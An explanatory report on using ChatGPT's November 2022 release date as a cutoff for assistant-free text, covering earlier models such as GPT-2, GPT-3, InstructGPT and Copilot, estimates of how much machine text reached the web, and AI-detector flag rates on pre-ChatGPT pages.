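# The ChatGPT release date as a cutoff for assistant-free training data

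## What the cutoff is and what people use it for

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Since then, researchers who need text that people wrote without such a program have often used the release date as a cutoff, keeping text from before it and discarding the rest. The rule is easy to apply because it requires only a date for each document and no judgement about the writing. People use it to build AI-text detectors, measure how much of the web language models now write, study word use, and train new language models on text written without a chatbot's help. In this report, "the cutoff" means 30 November 2022 unless another date is given.

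### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing called a corpus. The result is called a base model. If given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it example answers to requests or reward the kinds of answer that human judges prefer. Assistant output is text from any model that has had post-training, including ChatGPT. A corpus is assistant-free if it contains no assistant output.

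Assistant output gets into corpora because people paste it into ordinary documents. Wikipedia volunteers have collected many cases in *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page by WikiProject AI Cleanup. For example, a sentence in a November 2023 version of the article on the Chester Mental Health Center began "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022". A base model trained on such a page learns from a chatbot's disclaimer as if it were encyclopedia prose. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5.1 million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and concluded that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones through pages containing assistant output.

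ChatGPT text in the training corpus is a serious problem for studies of post-training. Suppose a researcher trains a base model on 5,000 example answers, none of which contains a refusal, and the finished model politely refuses some requests. The model may have generalised from the examples, or its corpus may have included thousands of ChatGPT refusals, so that the examples only brought out a habit it already had. Testing the base model before the extra training does not show which explanation is right, because a base model can almost never refuse under a plain prompt and still have learned what refusals look like.

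Let R(C, T) be the refusal rate of a model trained on corpus C and then given post-training T, with T = 0 for none. The before-and-after comparison gives R(C, T) − R(C, 0). The researcher wants R(C₀, T) − R(C₀, 0), where C₀ is the same corpus without its assistant output. The two differences are sure to agree only if the assistant output in C neither taught the model to refuse nor made it easier for T to bring out refusals, and few researchers can afford to train a second base model to check. If C contains no assistant output, C and C₀ are the same corpus, so the before-and-after comparison gives the difference the researcher wants.

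### The dates in use

The most straightforward use of ChatGPT's release date as a cutoff is in detector research. In *Learning to Rewrite*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a program to distinguish human paragraphs from machine-generated ones. They collected 200 human paragraphs in each of 21 subject areas, from Wikipedia, other sites and public datasets, and had four language models produce a counterpart to each. They excluded human text from after 30 November 2022 to keep AI-generated content out of the human half. All the text they collected from before the cutoff was therefore labelled human, and the detector learned from that label even if it was wrong. Their stated reason for the cutoff doesn't account for text generated by earlier models.

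Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used a cutoff eight months before ChatGPT's release. To estimate how many articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated, they used articles from before March 2022 as a baseline. Although OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed since June 2020, they held that significant public use began only with its successor, GPT-3.5, in March 2022 and "exploded" with ChatGPT. They probably also chose the date for convenience, since an existing collection of Wikipedia pages in their four languages ended then. They set two detectors so that each flagged at most 1% of the old articles, then subtracted the share of old articles flagged from the share of new articles flagged. This gave a lower bound on the AI-generated share, which was 4.36% for English.

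Visokay and colleagues chose January 2022 as their cutoff. Their pages come from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. They treat the 30 crawls from January 2019 to the end of 2021 as controls in which nearly every detector flag is a mistake. They did not use the five crawls between the cutoff and ChatGPT's release as controls. They concede that some web text from before 2022 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, but call the amount negligible because few people had adopted the models. They also reason that any machine text flagged in the controls would count as a false alarm, making the detector look worse than it is and the estimate for later years too low.

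Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) use the most cautious of these dates in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 34,925 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 of them, and used the rest to set the detectors' thresholds. Because the window ends four years before ChatGPT, they "assume" that it predates AI-assisted scientific writing, and they did not test the abstracts for it. The window also ends before GPT-2 appeared in 2019, though they do not give that as a reason. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, had already noted that people who test detectors normally take human essays from before ChatGPT "or even GPT-2".

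WikiProject AI Cleanup uses the same date to help keep Wikipedia editors from falsely accusing one another of using AI. The volunteer group lists the age of a text among the signs of human writing, and advises that AI use "can be safely ruled out" for any edit before 30 November 2022. The group grants that OpenAI had similarly powerful models earlier, but says these were paid services that lay people hardly knew about. It attributes any resemblance between older passages and chatbot prose to coincidence, which is likely in an encyclopedia of that size. Editors can check the age of a passage with tools such as Who Wrote That? and WikiBlame, which search an article's stored versions for the one in which the words first appeared. The rule seems sensible for its purpose, but it is one volunteer group's advice, and the Wikipedia community has not reviewed it as policy.

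An earlier cutoff lowers the risk of including AI text, but it also makes the human text less comparable to newer writing. Ardito pointed out that language changes, so a detector that has seen only old human text may flag new human text because it reads differently. Brooks and colleagues had to assume that old and new articles were otherwise comparable, and worried that years of editing had polished the old ones. Heavily edited old articles did score slightly higher for AI, which would inflate the false alarms in their baseline. Nakajima and Mizuno's old abstracts had come through publishing and indexing systems with straight quotation marks and "CO(2)" for carbon dioxide, while the models' rewrites had curved quotation marks and proper subscripts. A detector could have separated the two by typography alone, so they converted everything to the plain forms before training their own detectors.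 The conversion altered 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts.

### Low-background steel and the end of wordfreq

Many people who collect pre-ChatGPT text compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmaking draws in air, which has carried traces of radioactive fallout since then, so newer steel is slightly radioactive. Some specialist jobs require the older metal, according to Chemistry World's *Low-background steel*. One source was the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled in 1919 to keep it from the British, according to The Register (2025).

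Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, applied the idea to training data on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), an essay on the analogy, credits him with an early version and says others reached it independently. John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, did most to spread it. In March 2023 he registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai and began posting there about datasets from before the 2022 AI boom. He presented the project again in a blog post, *Low-background Steel* (2025), subtitled "content without AI contamination".

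The comparison with low-background steel conveys the worry well but makes the boundary look sharper than it is. No steel contained bomb fallout before July 1945, because no atomic bomb had been detonated, but programs had already written prose that was published well before ChatGPT's release. People rely on the date because no test for machine-written text is as reliable as a radiation counter is for steel.

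Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a project that needed a steady supply of new human text. It recorded how often people use words in more than 40 languages, drawing on Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. 404 Media reported that she stopped because generative AI spam had spoiled the web as a source. In her note, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also gave a reason unrelated to data quality. She wrote that collecting a lot of text in many languages used to be reasonable, but the tools for it are now mostly used to train generative AI, and people are rightly defensive about their writing. She did not want to be involved in anything that could benefit generative AI or be confused with it.

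A cutoff addresses her complaint about spam, at least for the past, because the existing counts remain a record of earlier usage. Her other objection still applies, since the people who wrote the old text never agreed to its use either.

### Four claims behind one date

When researchers describe a corpus as "pre-ChatGPT", they may have any of four claims in mind. Each is stronger than the one above it.

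1. *No ChatGPT text.* Nothing in the corpus came from ChatGPT itself.
2. *No text from any instruction-trained model.* Nothing came from a model with post-training to follow requests, whoever made it. This is what assistant-free means.
3. *No language-model text.* Nothing came from base models either, GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 among them.
4. *No machine-written text.* Nothing came from older software such as template programs or machine translation.

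Documents from before the release contain no ChatGPT text, provided their dates are right and one disregards whatever OpenAI's staff and testers produced earlier. They may still contain text from other instruction-trained models, because OpenAI was already selling access to such models. The argument about access made by Wikipedia's volunteers is a fair reason to think there was little such text, but it cannot show that there was none. Excluding all language-model text requires a much earlier date, and of the dates above, only the end of the PNAS window comes before GPT-2.

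No cutoff date guarantees that web text is free of machine-written pages. Brooks and colleagues mention that the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia contain millions of pages that editors created with automatic methods, which were in use long before ChatGPT. To call a dataset "human-written" in the literal sense, a researcher has to exclude such pages in some other way.

How much leakage a project can tolerate depends on its purpose, and a survey can tolerate some. The simplest correction for detector error takes the share of new pages flagged, subtracts the false-positive rate (the share of human pages wrongly flagged), and divides the result by the sensitivity (the share of AI pages caught) minus the false-positive rate. If a share p of the new pages and a share q of the supposedly human control pages are machine-written, and the detector catches old and new machine text equally often,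 the estimate is (p − q)/(1 − q). With p at 24% and q at 0.5%, the survey would report 23.6%. Visokay and colleagues fitted a far more elaborate model, but this small difference is why a nearly clean control period is good enough for their survey.

Word counts are more easily distorted. If a language model uses a word twenty times as often as people do, and its output makes up 1% of the corpus, the measured frequency of that word is 19% too high. The measured frequencies of words it uses about as often as people do hardly change.

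Small amounts of assistant output are most likely to be a problem for the study of post-training, because the number of documents may matter as well as their share. An average Common Crawl snapshot in the survey by Visokay and colleagues held about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. If one page in ten thousand contained assistant output, that would still be 159,000 pages, far more than the 5,000 example answers in the case above. Experiments would be needed to show whether that many pages, scattered among so much other writing, would noticeably change a base model. Even if the share is negligible for a survey of the web, it would take further argument to show that it is negligible for studying post-training.

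None of the four claims covers text *about* assistants, and a date cutoff removes only some of it. For decades before 2022, people described helpful computers in novels and films. They also reviewed Siri and Alexa and published papers on how a dialogue system should behave. Because humans wrote this text, it may stay in an assistant-free corpus, and a base model can learn from it how a helpful machine is supposed to talk without reading any assistant output. The cutoff does remove the enormous amount of human commentary on ChatGPT, along with ChatGPT's output. If a model trained on older text turns out less assistant-like than one trained on newer text, the loss of either the commentary or the output could be the cause.

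## Language models and chatbots that wrote text before ChatGPT

OpenAI's customers could generate assistant output from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. By then, chatbots had existed for more than half a century, and for over a year anyone had been able to download a model that wrote passable news prose. Whether a program's output could be in a "pre-ChatGPT" corpus depends on when the program came out, who could use it and what its makers had trained it to do.

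### Chatbots and GPT-2

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. It searched each typed line for keywords and filled in a ready-made reply. Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put on the web in 2008, picked its replies from lines that people had typed to it in earlier conversations. People copied exchanges with both programs into articles and forum posts, from which a language model can learn how a conversation with a machine usually goes. These exchanges are not assistant output, and neither is the text that machine translation and article-writing bots were adding to the web in those years, because none of these systems was a language model trained to answer requests.

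GPT-2 was the first language model whose prose spread widely outside research. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which describes a model trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Fearing misuse, OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In a follow-up that August, it listed what others had done with the model. The programmer Adam King had opened TalkToTransformer.com in May, where visitors could have GPT-2 continue any text they typed, and more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. OpenAI had also put some GPT-2 text on the web itself by publishing a dataset of the model's outputs for research on detection.

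OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. From then on, anyone with a suitable computer could run it privately. OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that it could not be aware of every threat. Readers might not have noticed that a text was generated by GPT-2. In a Cornell University test that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had already selected the better GPT-2 samples, as someone trying to pass off machine text presumably would.

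Wikipedia's volunteers argue that models before ChatGPT were little-known paid services, which fits GPT-3. GPT-2 was free, but its writing was much weaker, and its longer passages tended to become incoherent.

### The GPT-3 API

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, by request, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers and got text back, but customers could not download the model itself. OpenAI (2020) said it would review each customer's software before it went live and cut off customers who used the model for spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Some companies had used the API before the launch, and VentureBeat named Reddit and the companion chatbot Replika among the pilot users.

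By September the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications, and OpenAI (2020) announced that it would also license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. Its rules barred customers from knowingly generating spam, deceptive content or political campaign material, among other things (OpenAI, 2021). These rules probably kept some GPT-3 text off the web, but they allowed customers to publish other generated text, such as product descriptions.

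### Models trained to follow instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3 with post-training. They became the API's default on 27 January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), they had already been in beta on the API for more than a year, and a footnote dates the first deployed version to January 2021. VentureBeat described the 2021 phase as a pilot with select customers. So assistant output could have reached the web from a small group of customers in 2021, and from ordinary API users in the ten months before ChatGPT.

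Other developers had also begun training models to follow instructions. Two of these models, FLAN and T0, came out in autumn 2021 and were trained mostly on academic language tasks. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with both in its announcement and found that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent.

In August 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States. Character.AI, where users create and chat with fictional characters, opened to the public in September. Their developers had trained both more for conversation than for carrying out tasks, and most of what the chatbots wrote stayed in private chats. A strict definition of "assistant-free" would still exclude any of this text that users posted elsewhere, because it came from language models trained to respond to people.

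The last release before ChatGPT was text-davinci-003, two days earlier. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* dates it to 28 November, and the change that added it to OpenAI's public programming guide, Eleti (2022), *Update README for text-davinci-003*, has the same date.

| Release | Date | Who could use it | Trained to follow instructions? | Where its text went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
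| ELIZA | 1966 | At first, users of university computers | No; fixed rules | Transcripts in books and articles |
| Cleverbot | 2008 | Anyone online | No; reused people's lines | Its own site, and excerpts that users posted |
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Anyone; the full model from November | No | Anywhere, including a public dataset of samples |
| GPT-3 API | 11 June 2020 | Approved applicants | No | Customers' products and websites |
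| First InstructGPT version | January 2021 | Some API customers | Yes | Customers' products and websites |
| GitHub Copilot, preview | 29 June 2021 | A limited number of programmers | No; continued code | Private and public source code |
| API without a waiting list | 18 November 2021 | Developers in supported countries | Some models | Customers' products and websites |
| InstructGPT as API default | 27 January 2022 | All API customers | Yes | Customers' products and websites |
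| GitHub Copilot, general release | 21 June 2022 | Any programmer, for a fee | No; continued code | Private and public source code |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | The public in the United States | Mainly for conversation | Mostly private chats |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Anyone online | Mainly for conversation | Mostly private chats |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | All API customers | Yes | Customers' products and websites |

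A text described as written "with GPT-3" may or may not be assistant output, because OpenAI sold both base and instruction-trained models under that name. The version name usually shows which kind was used. When OpenAI announced the retirement of its older models in 2023, the list included four base models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The instruction-trained models on the list had "instruct" in their names or began with "text-", as in text-davinci-002. OpenAI uses the name *davinci-002* for a later base model that replaced curie and davinci, but Scale AI's article uses it for the instruction-trained text-davinci-002.

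### Continuations and answers

OpenAI illustrated the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT by publishing their responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

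GPT-3's reply was a reasonable prediction, because on a web page a line like the request is probably one item in a list of exercises, and the next line is most likely another exercise. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage".

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in stages. The contractors wrote example answers to requests, most of which came from API customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure,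 called reinforcement learning from human feedback, used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT, which is why their text is similar and GPT-3's is generally different. Both instruction-trained models address the person who asked, attempt the task and stop when it is done. GPT-3 instead continues the prompt in the same style. Given the opening of a travel blog, it writes more travel blog, and given several questions with short answers, it answers the next question briefly. Published GPT-3 text can therefore be repetitive or false without sounding like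 an assistant. For a researcher who wants to know where a model learned to behave like ChatGPT, InstructGPT answers in the training data are a bigger problem than the same amount of GPT-3 blog posts.

The resemblance to ChatGPT also grew from one version to the next. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* compares two models' answers to a programmer who asked for suitable web application frameworks and their pros and cons. The older text-davinci-002 named three in a short paragraph and said that each had advantages and disadvantages, without listing any. The newer text-davinci-003 gave a numbered list with pros and cons for each framework, a layout that ChatGPT would soon make familiar. This is only one prompt, but a difference in training could plausibly explain the change. Scale AI says OpenAI trained the older model to imitate human answers and the model's own best-rated answers, and used full reinforcement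 learning only for the newer one.

Refusals may also have been rarer in the early models. In January 2022 OpenAI wrote that its models would need to refuse certain instructions and that getting them to do so reliably was an open research problem. If so, assistant output from before ChatGPT would teach a base model to answer requests more than to decline them. It would then be a smaller problem for the study of refusals described earlier than the same amount of ChatGPT text, but still a problem for a study of helpfulness.

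### Computer code

For computer code, ChatGPT's release date is about seventeen months too late as a cutoff. On 29 June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub opened a limited preview of Copilot, a program that suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types (GitHub, 2021). Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a large amount of public source code. OpenAI (2021) also offered Codex through its API, in private beta, from August 2021. Copilot went on general sale on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month, and GitHub (2022) made it free for students and for the maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose code is the kind that ends up in training corpora.

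ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports that 1.2 million developers had taken part in the preview by the time Copilot became generally available, and that GitHub found they accepted only 26% of its suggestions. GitHub (2023) later reported that Copilot had been generating 27% of its users' code in June 2022. The first percentage measures suggestions and the second measures code, so a developer could reject most suggestions and still have the accepted ones make up a quarter of a file. Both figures come from the company that sells Copilot, and neither measures its share of all the code on GitHub, since most programmers were not using it.

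*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent estimate. The researchers trained a detector to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 31 million functions from public GitHub projects between 2019 and 2024. For developers in the United States, they estimated that the AI-written share rose from 0% in 2020 to about 30% at the end of 2024. The share jumped after the Copilot preview, after ChatGPT's release, and after the release of GPT-4 and its rivals. The first jump suggests that a measurable amount of machine-written code was entering public projects well before ChatGPT.

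The early part of their curve may well be too low. They trained the detector on AI-written examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all later than the Codex model behind the first Copilot. They also counted only functions in which a developer had changed more than 80% of the lines, so the estimate misses a Copilot suggestion that completed two lines of a function otherwise written by a person. They took their examples of human code mainly from 2018 because functions from that year predate capable AI tools.

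A researcher who needs code that no language model helped to write needs a cutoff no later than June 2021. A cutoff before July 2019 would be safer, because Deep TabNine, a code completer built on GPT-2, was released that month. No cutoff in recent decades would exclude all code typed with automatic help. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Java programmers already used code completion widely by 2006, though those tools mostly saved them from looking things up in the documentation.

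The mismatch matters less for a corpus that only has to be assistant-free. The first Copilot used Codex mainly to continue the code and comments already in a file, so its suggestions read like more of the same file and seldom like a reply to a request. A corpus containing these suggestions is not free of language-model text, but it can still be free of text from instruction-trained models.

### How people used GPT-3

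OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gives the best public figure for early use. It reported in March 2021 that the models were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers. The models were clearly heavily used a year before March 2022, when Brooks and colleagues thought significant public use began, but little of that text may have appeared where the public could read it.

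Most of the applications OpenAI described were not publishing tools. Viable used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback for the companies that received it. Algolia, which sells search software, used it to find answers in its clients' documents, and Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a virtual character. A web crawler would never collect most of the text in these examples. AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* described the model's daily output as mostly for commercial applications.

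Customers of marketing tools, by contrast, wanted text to publish. Copy.ai and Jasper, two start-ups built on GPT-3, sold subscriptions to software that drafted advertisements, product descriptions and blog posts. In January 2022, VentureBeat mentioned marketing materials as an established use of language models. A shop that put a generated product description on its site had no reason to say that a program had drafted it, and OpenAI's rules against spam did not stop shops from using these tools.

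In a few well-known cases, people posted GPT-3's writing as if a human had written it. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a blog of GPT-3 posts under an invented name. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and only a few readers voiced suspicion before he revealed that GPT-3 had written it. That October, an account on the forum AskReddit turned out to be a bot that used GPT-3 through the website Philosopher AI. It had been posting for about a week, at times roughly once a minute.

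People know about the first case because Porr told them, and about the second because no human writes essays at that speed. Someone who posted one GPT-3 article a week and kept quiet would probably have escaped notice, so the total can't be estimated from known cases. Both known cases date from before January 2021, so the text came from base GPT-3 and is not assistant output.

Machine text can enter a corpus even when its publisher labels it. In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an article by GPT-3 about why people should not fear AI, with a note explaining how the newspaper had produced it. A program that collects training text may keep the article and drop the note.

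### From words generated to words published

OpenAI's daily figure gives a rough total for GPT-3's output before ChatGPT. From 25 March 2021, when OpenAI published the figure, to 30 November 2022 is 615 days. At a constant 4.5 billion words a day, the models would have generated

615 × 4.5 billion ≈ 2.77 trillion words.

The true total was probably higher. OpenAI said traffic was still growing, and it later removed the waiting list. The calculation also leaves out Microsoft's use of GPT-3 under its licence, other developers' models, and everything before that March.

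Only some of those words became public. Let W be the number of words generated, f the share that people published on the open web, c the share of the published text that a given crawl collected, and L the number of generated words on a typical page. The number of affected pages in the crawl is then

N = W × f × c / L.

OpenAI's figure gives an estimate of W, but nobody has published a value for f. The table below uses 500 words for L and 1 for c, as if one snapshot had caught every such page. It compares the results with an average Common Crawl snapshot, which has 1.59 billion usable pages.

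| Share published (f) | Words published | Pages of 500 words | Share of the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7 billion | 55 million | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.77 billion | 5.5 million | 0.35% |
| 0.01% | 277 million | 550,000 | 0.035% |

None of these values for f is obviously unreasonable. If marketing tools produced 2% of the words and their customers published a fifth of those words, f would be 0.4% even with nothing published from the other applications. If customers threw away nearly every draft, or if games and chatbots accounted for almost all the traffic, f could be far below 0.01%. A real crawl also misses many pages, which lowers every number in the last column.

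This uncertainty hardly matters for a survey of the web. At the constant rate, the models had generated about 1.26 trillion words between March and the end of 2021, when Visokay and colleagues' control period ended. If people had published 0.1% of those words and a single crawl had captured them all, they would make up 0.16% of the crawl's pages, less than the 0.5% that barely changed the estimate in the earlier example.

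The study of post-training has less room for error. InstructGPT was the default for 307 days before ChatGPT, long enough to generate about 1.4 trillion words at the constant rate. This estimate assumes that instruction-trained models wrote all of them, although some customers surely kept using base GPT-3. The share considered earlier, one page in ten thousand of an average snapshot, is 159,000 pages or about 80 million words. People would have needed to publish only about one generated word in 17,000 to fill that many pages, if the crawl found every page. It would be hard to rule out such a small share with what is known about the API's customers.

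A model's release date can rule it out as the source of older text. GPT-2 did not write a passage that was already public in 2018, and the InstructGPT models that OpenAI deployed in January 2021 did not write one that was public in December 2020. An instruction-trained model could have written a page from the summer of 2022, but release dates can't show whether one did. Finding out how many pages in a corpus came from such models requires examining the pages themselves.

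## What AI detectors find in web pages from before ChatGPT

Several research groups have run AI detectors on web pages from before ChatGPT's release, mostly to learn how often the detectors are wrong. The detectors flagged between 1% and 5% of old English pages, depending on their settings, and nearly all of these flags were probably mistakes. The pages could still include a small amount of machine-generated text, but estimates of how much depend on how well detectors recognise text from GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

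### What a flag rate measures

The share of pages that a detector flags, F, depends on the share of pages that a language model wrote (p, the prevalence), the sensitivity (s) and the false-positive rate (e):

F = p × s + (1 − p) × e

The first term covers machine-written pages the detector catches, and the second covers human-written pages it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives the correction described earlier, p = (F − e) / (s − e).

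If p is close to zero, almost all the flags are false positives, and F is little help in estimating p. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72% flags 4.5% of a set of old pages. That result fits a false-positive rate of 4.5% with no machine text, but it fits a false-positive rate of 3.8% with 1% machine text equally well. If the detector produced no false positives, p would be about 6.3%, so the flag rate alone shows only that p is between zero and about 6.3%. Narrowing that range requires more evidence, such as a better detector's results on the same pages or a change in the flag rate over time.

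### Flags on pages from 2019 to 2021

The largest set of results comes from the 30 snapshots from before 2022 that Visokay and colleagues treated as human-written. They estimated from their full set of 71 snapshots that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

The researchers used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a small language model that Pangram Labs trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how well a language model predicts a text, adjusts for how hard the text is to predict in general, and flags it if it is unusually predictable.

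The researchers set both detectors to wrongly flag 1% of the human text in collections made for testing detectors. On real web pages the error rates were higher. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of old pages that combined English with another language. Binoculars flagged 3.0% and 2.8%. The rates for English-only pages also varied with the kind of page:

| Old English-only pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
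|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| On .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| On .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| On the most-linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| On the least-linked sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The detectors' flags on pages from before ChatGPT look more like errors than early AI text. Open Pangram flagged long pages and .com sites most, while Binoculars flagged short pages and .edu sites most. If both were detecting GPT-3 text, they should have found it on roughly the same kinds of pages. Open Pangram also flagged the most-linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, almost three times as often as the least-linked ones, which include small businesses and personal sites. AI text later became more common on the least-linked sites, reaching 27.5% of their pages by August 2026, compared with 11.6% on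 the most-linked. Open Pangram's flags on old pages also clustered within certain websites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that the sites' templates triggered them.

Among 1.77 million old pages in English or partly in English, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, slightly fewer than the roughly 5,422 expected by chance. This is weak evidence against hidden AI text, because Binoculars performed poorly on web pages. Even in the most recent snapshots, where much of what Open Pangram flags really is AI text, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages Open Pangram flagged. If 0.1% of the old pages had been machine-written, the overlap would have grown by only about 100 pages, which is within the normal variation of a count that size.

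A check with Pangram 4, the same company's commercial detector, is more informative. Visokay and colleagues drew 670 pages at random from each of the 30 old snapshots, 20,100 in all, and ran Pangram 4 on up to 750 words of each. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 found no AI-written or AI-assisted passage in any of those 1,593, and it flagged only two other pages.

Pangram 4 is clearly a better detector than Open Pangram on texts of known origin. RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, contains text from many language models, most of them in use around 2023. Open Pangram caught 72% of the RAID texts that Visokay and colleagues tested, and their figures for the overlap between the two detectors imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87%. The two products tend to miss the same texts, as one might expect since they share a developer, so there may be machine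 text that both miss. But that can't explain the 1,593 disputed pages, because Open Pangram flagged them. If a large share of those pages had been machine-written, Pangram 4 would probably have flagged many of them too.

### Why the survey still reports AI text in 2019

Visokay and colleagues nevertheless estimate that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages contained AI text in 2019, depending on how central the website was in the web's link network. These estimates probably come from how their statistical model divides up the flags, rather than from real contamination of the old web.

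The model estimated how many flags on old pages were errors and how many were correct. The researchers started from an assumed AI-text prevalence of about 1% for a typical page in the first snapshot and let the data adjust it. They did this instead of fixing the prevalence at zero for the old snapshots so that the model would allow for some text from early generators. For Open Pangram, the fitted false-positive rate was below the observed flag rate in every category of page, and the model counted the difference as AI text.

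That interpretation is implausible because the first snapshot dates from January 2019, before OpenAI had announced GPT-2. Also, if even 0.8% of the pages in the Pangram 4 check had been machine-written, there would have been about 160 such pages, and Pangram 4 would have had to miss more than 95% of them. The estimate for 2019 more likely reflects remaining uncertainty about Open Pangram's errors.

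The assumed starting share has little effect on the survey's main result. When the researchers raised it from 1% to 5% in one version of the model, the estimate for August 2026 stayed at 22.9%. But anyone citing the survey on how much AI text the web contained before ChatGPT should use the Pangram 4 check, not the model's early estimates.

### Flag rates up to ChatGPT's release

The old pages in that survey stop at the end of 2021, a month before InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. The following ten months matter most for assistant output, and the best evidence for them is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Bestvater, Smith and colleagues sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran Open Pangram on all 490,000. The table gives the percentage flagged in each half-year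 around ChatGPT's release.

| Half-year | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2021 | 1.09% | 0.83% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| July to December 2021 | 1.04% | 1.02% | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| January to June 2022 | 1.08% | 0.68% | 0.51% | 0.39% |
| July to December 2022 | 1.07% | 0.63% | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| January to June 2023 | 1.63% | 0.90% | 0.56% | 0.34% |

The rate on .com sites stayed within 0.05 points for two years, then rose by more than half a point in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That rise is about five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It also shows that the survey could detect a fairly small increase in AI text.

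Pew Research Center attributes the 1% to detector error. To check, its researchers ran 62,370 pages from seven snapshots through Pangram 3.3, another commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. Some of their largest differences were in the early snapshots, where Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages and Pangram 3.3 flagged very few. The researchers advise against treating the early flags as evidence of meaningful amounts of AI writing.

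Open Pangram flagged 5.2% of old .com pages in the survey by Visokay and colleagues but about 1.1% in Pew's. Pew's researchers chose their threshold to match the commercial detector, kept all of a page's body text, and drew a simple random sample. Visokay and colleagues extracted only the main text and deliberately took extra pages from well-linked sites. Any of these differences could have changed the rate. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a particular detector, threshold, and kind of text, and researchers can't safely reuse one from another study.

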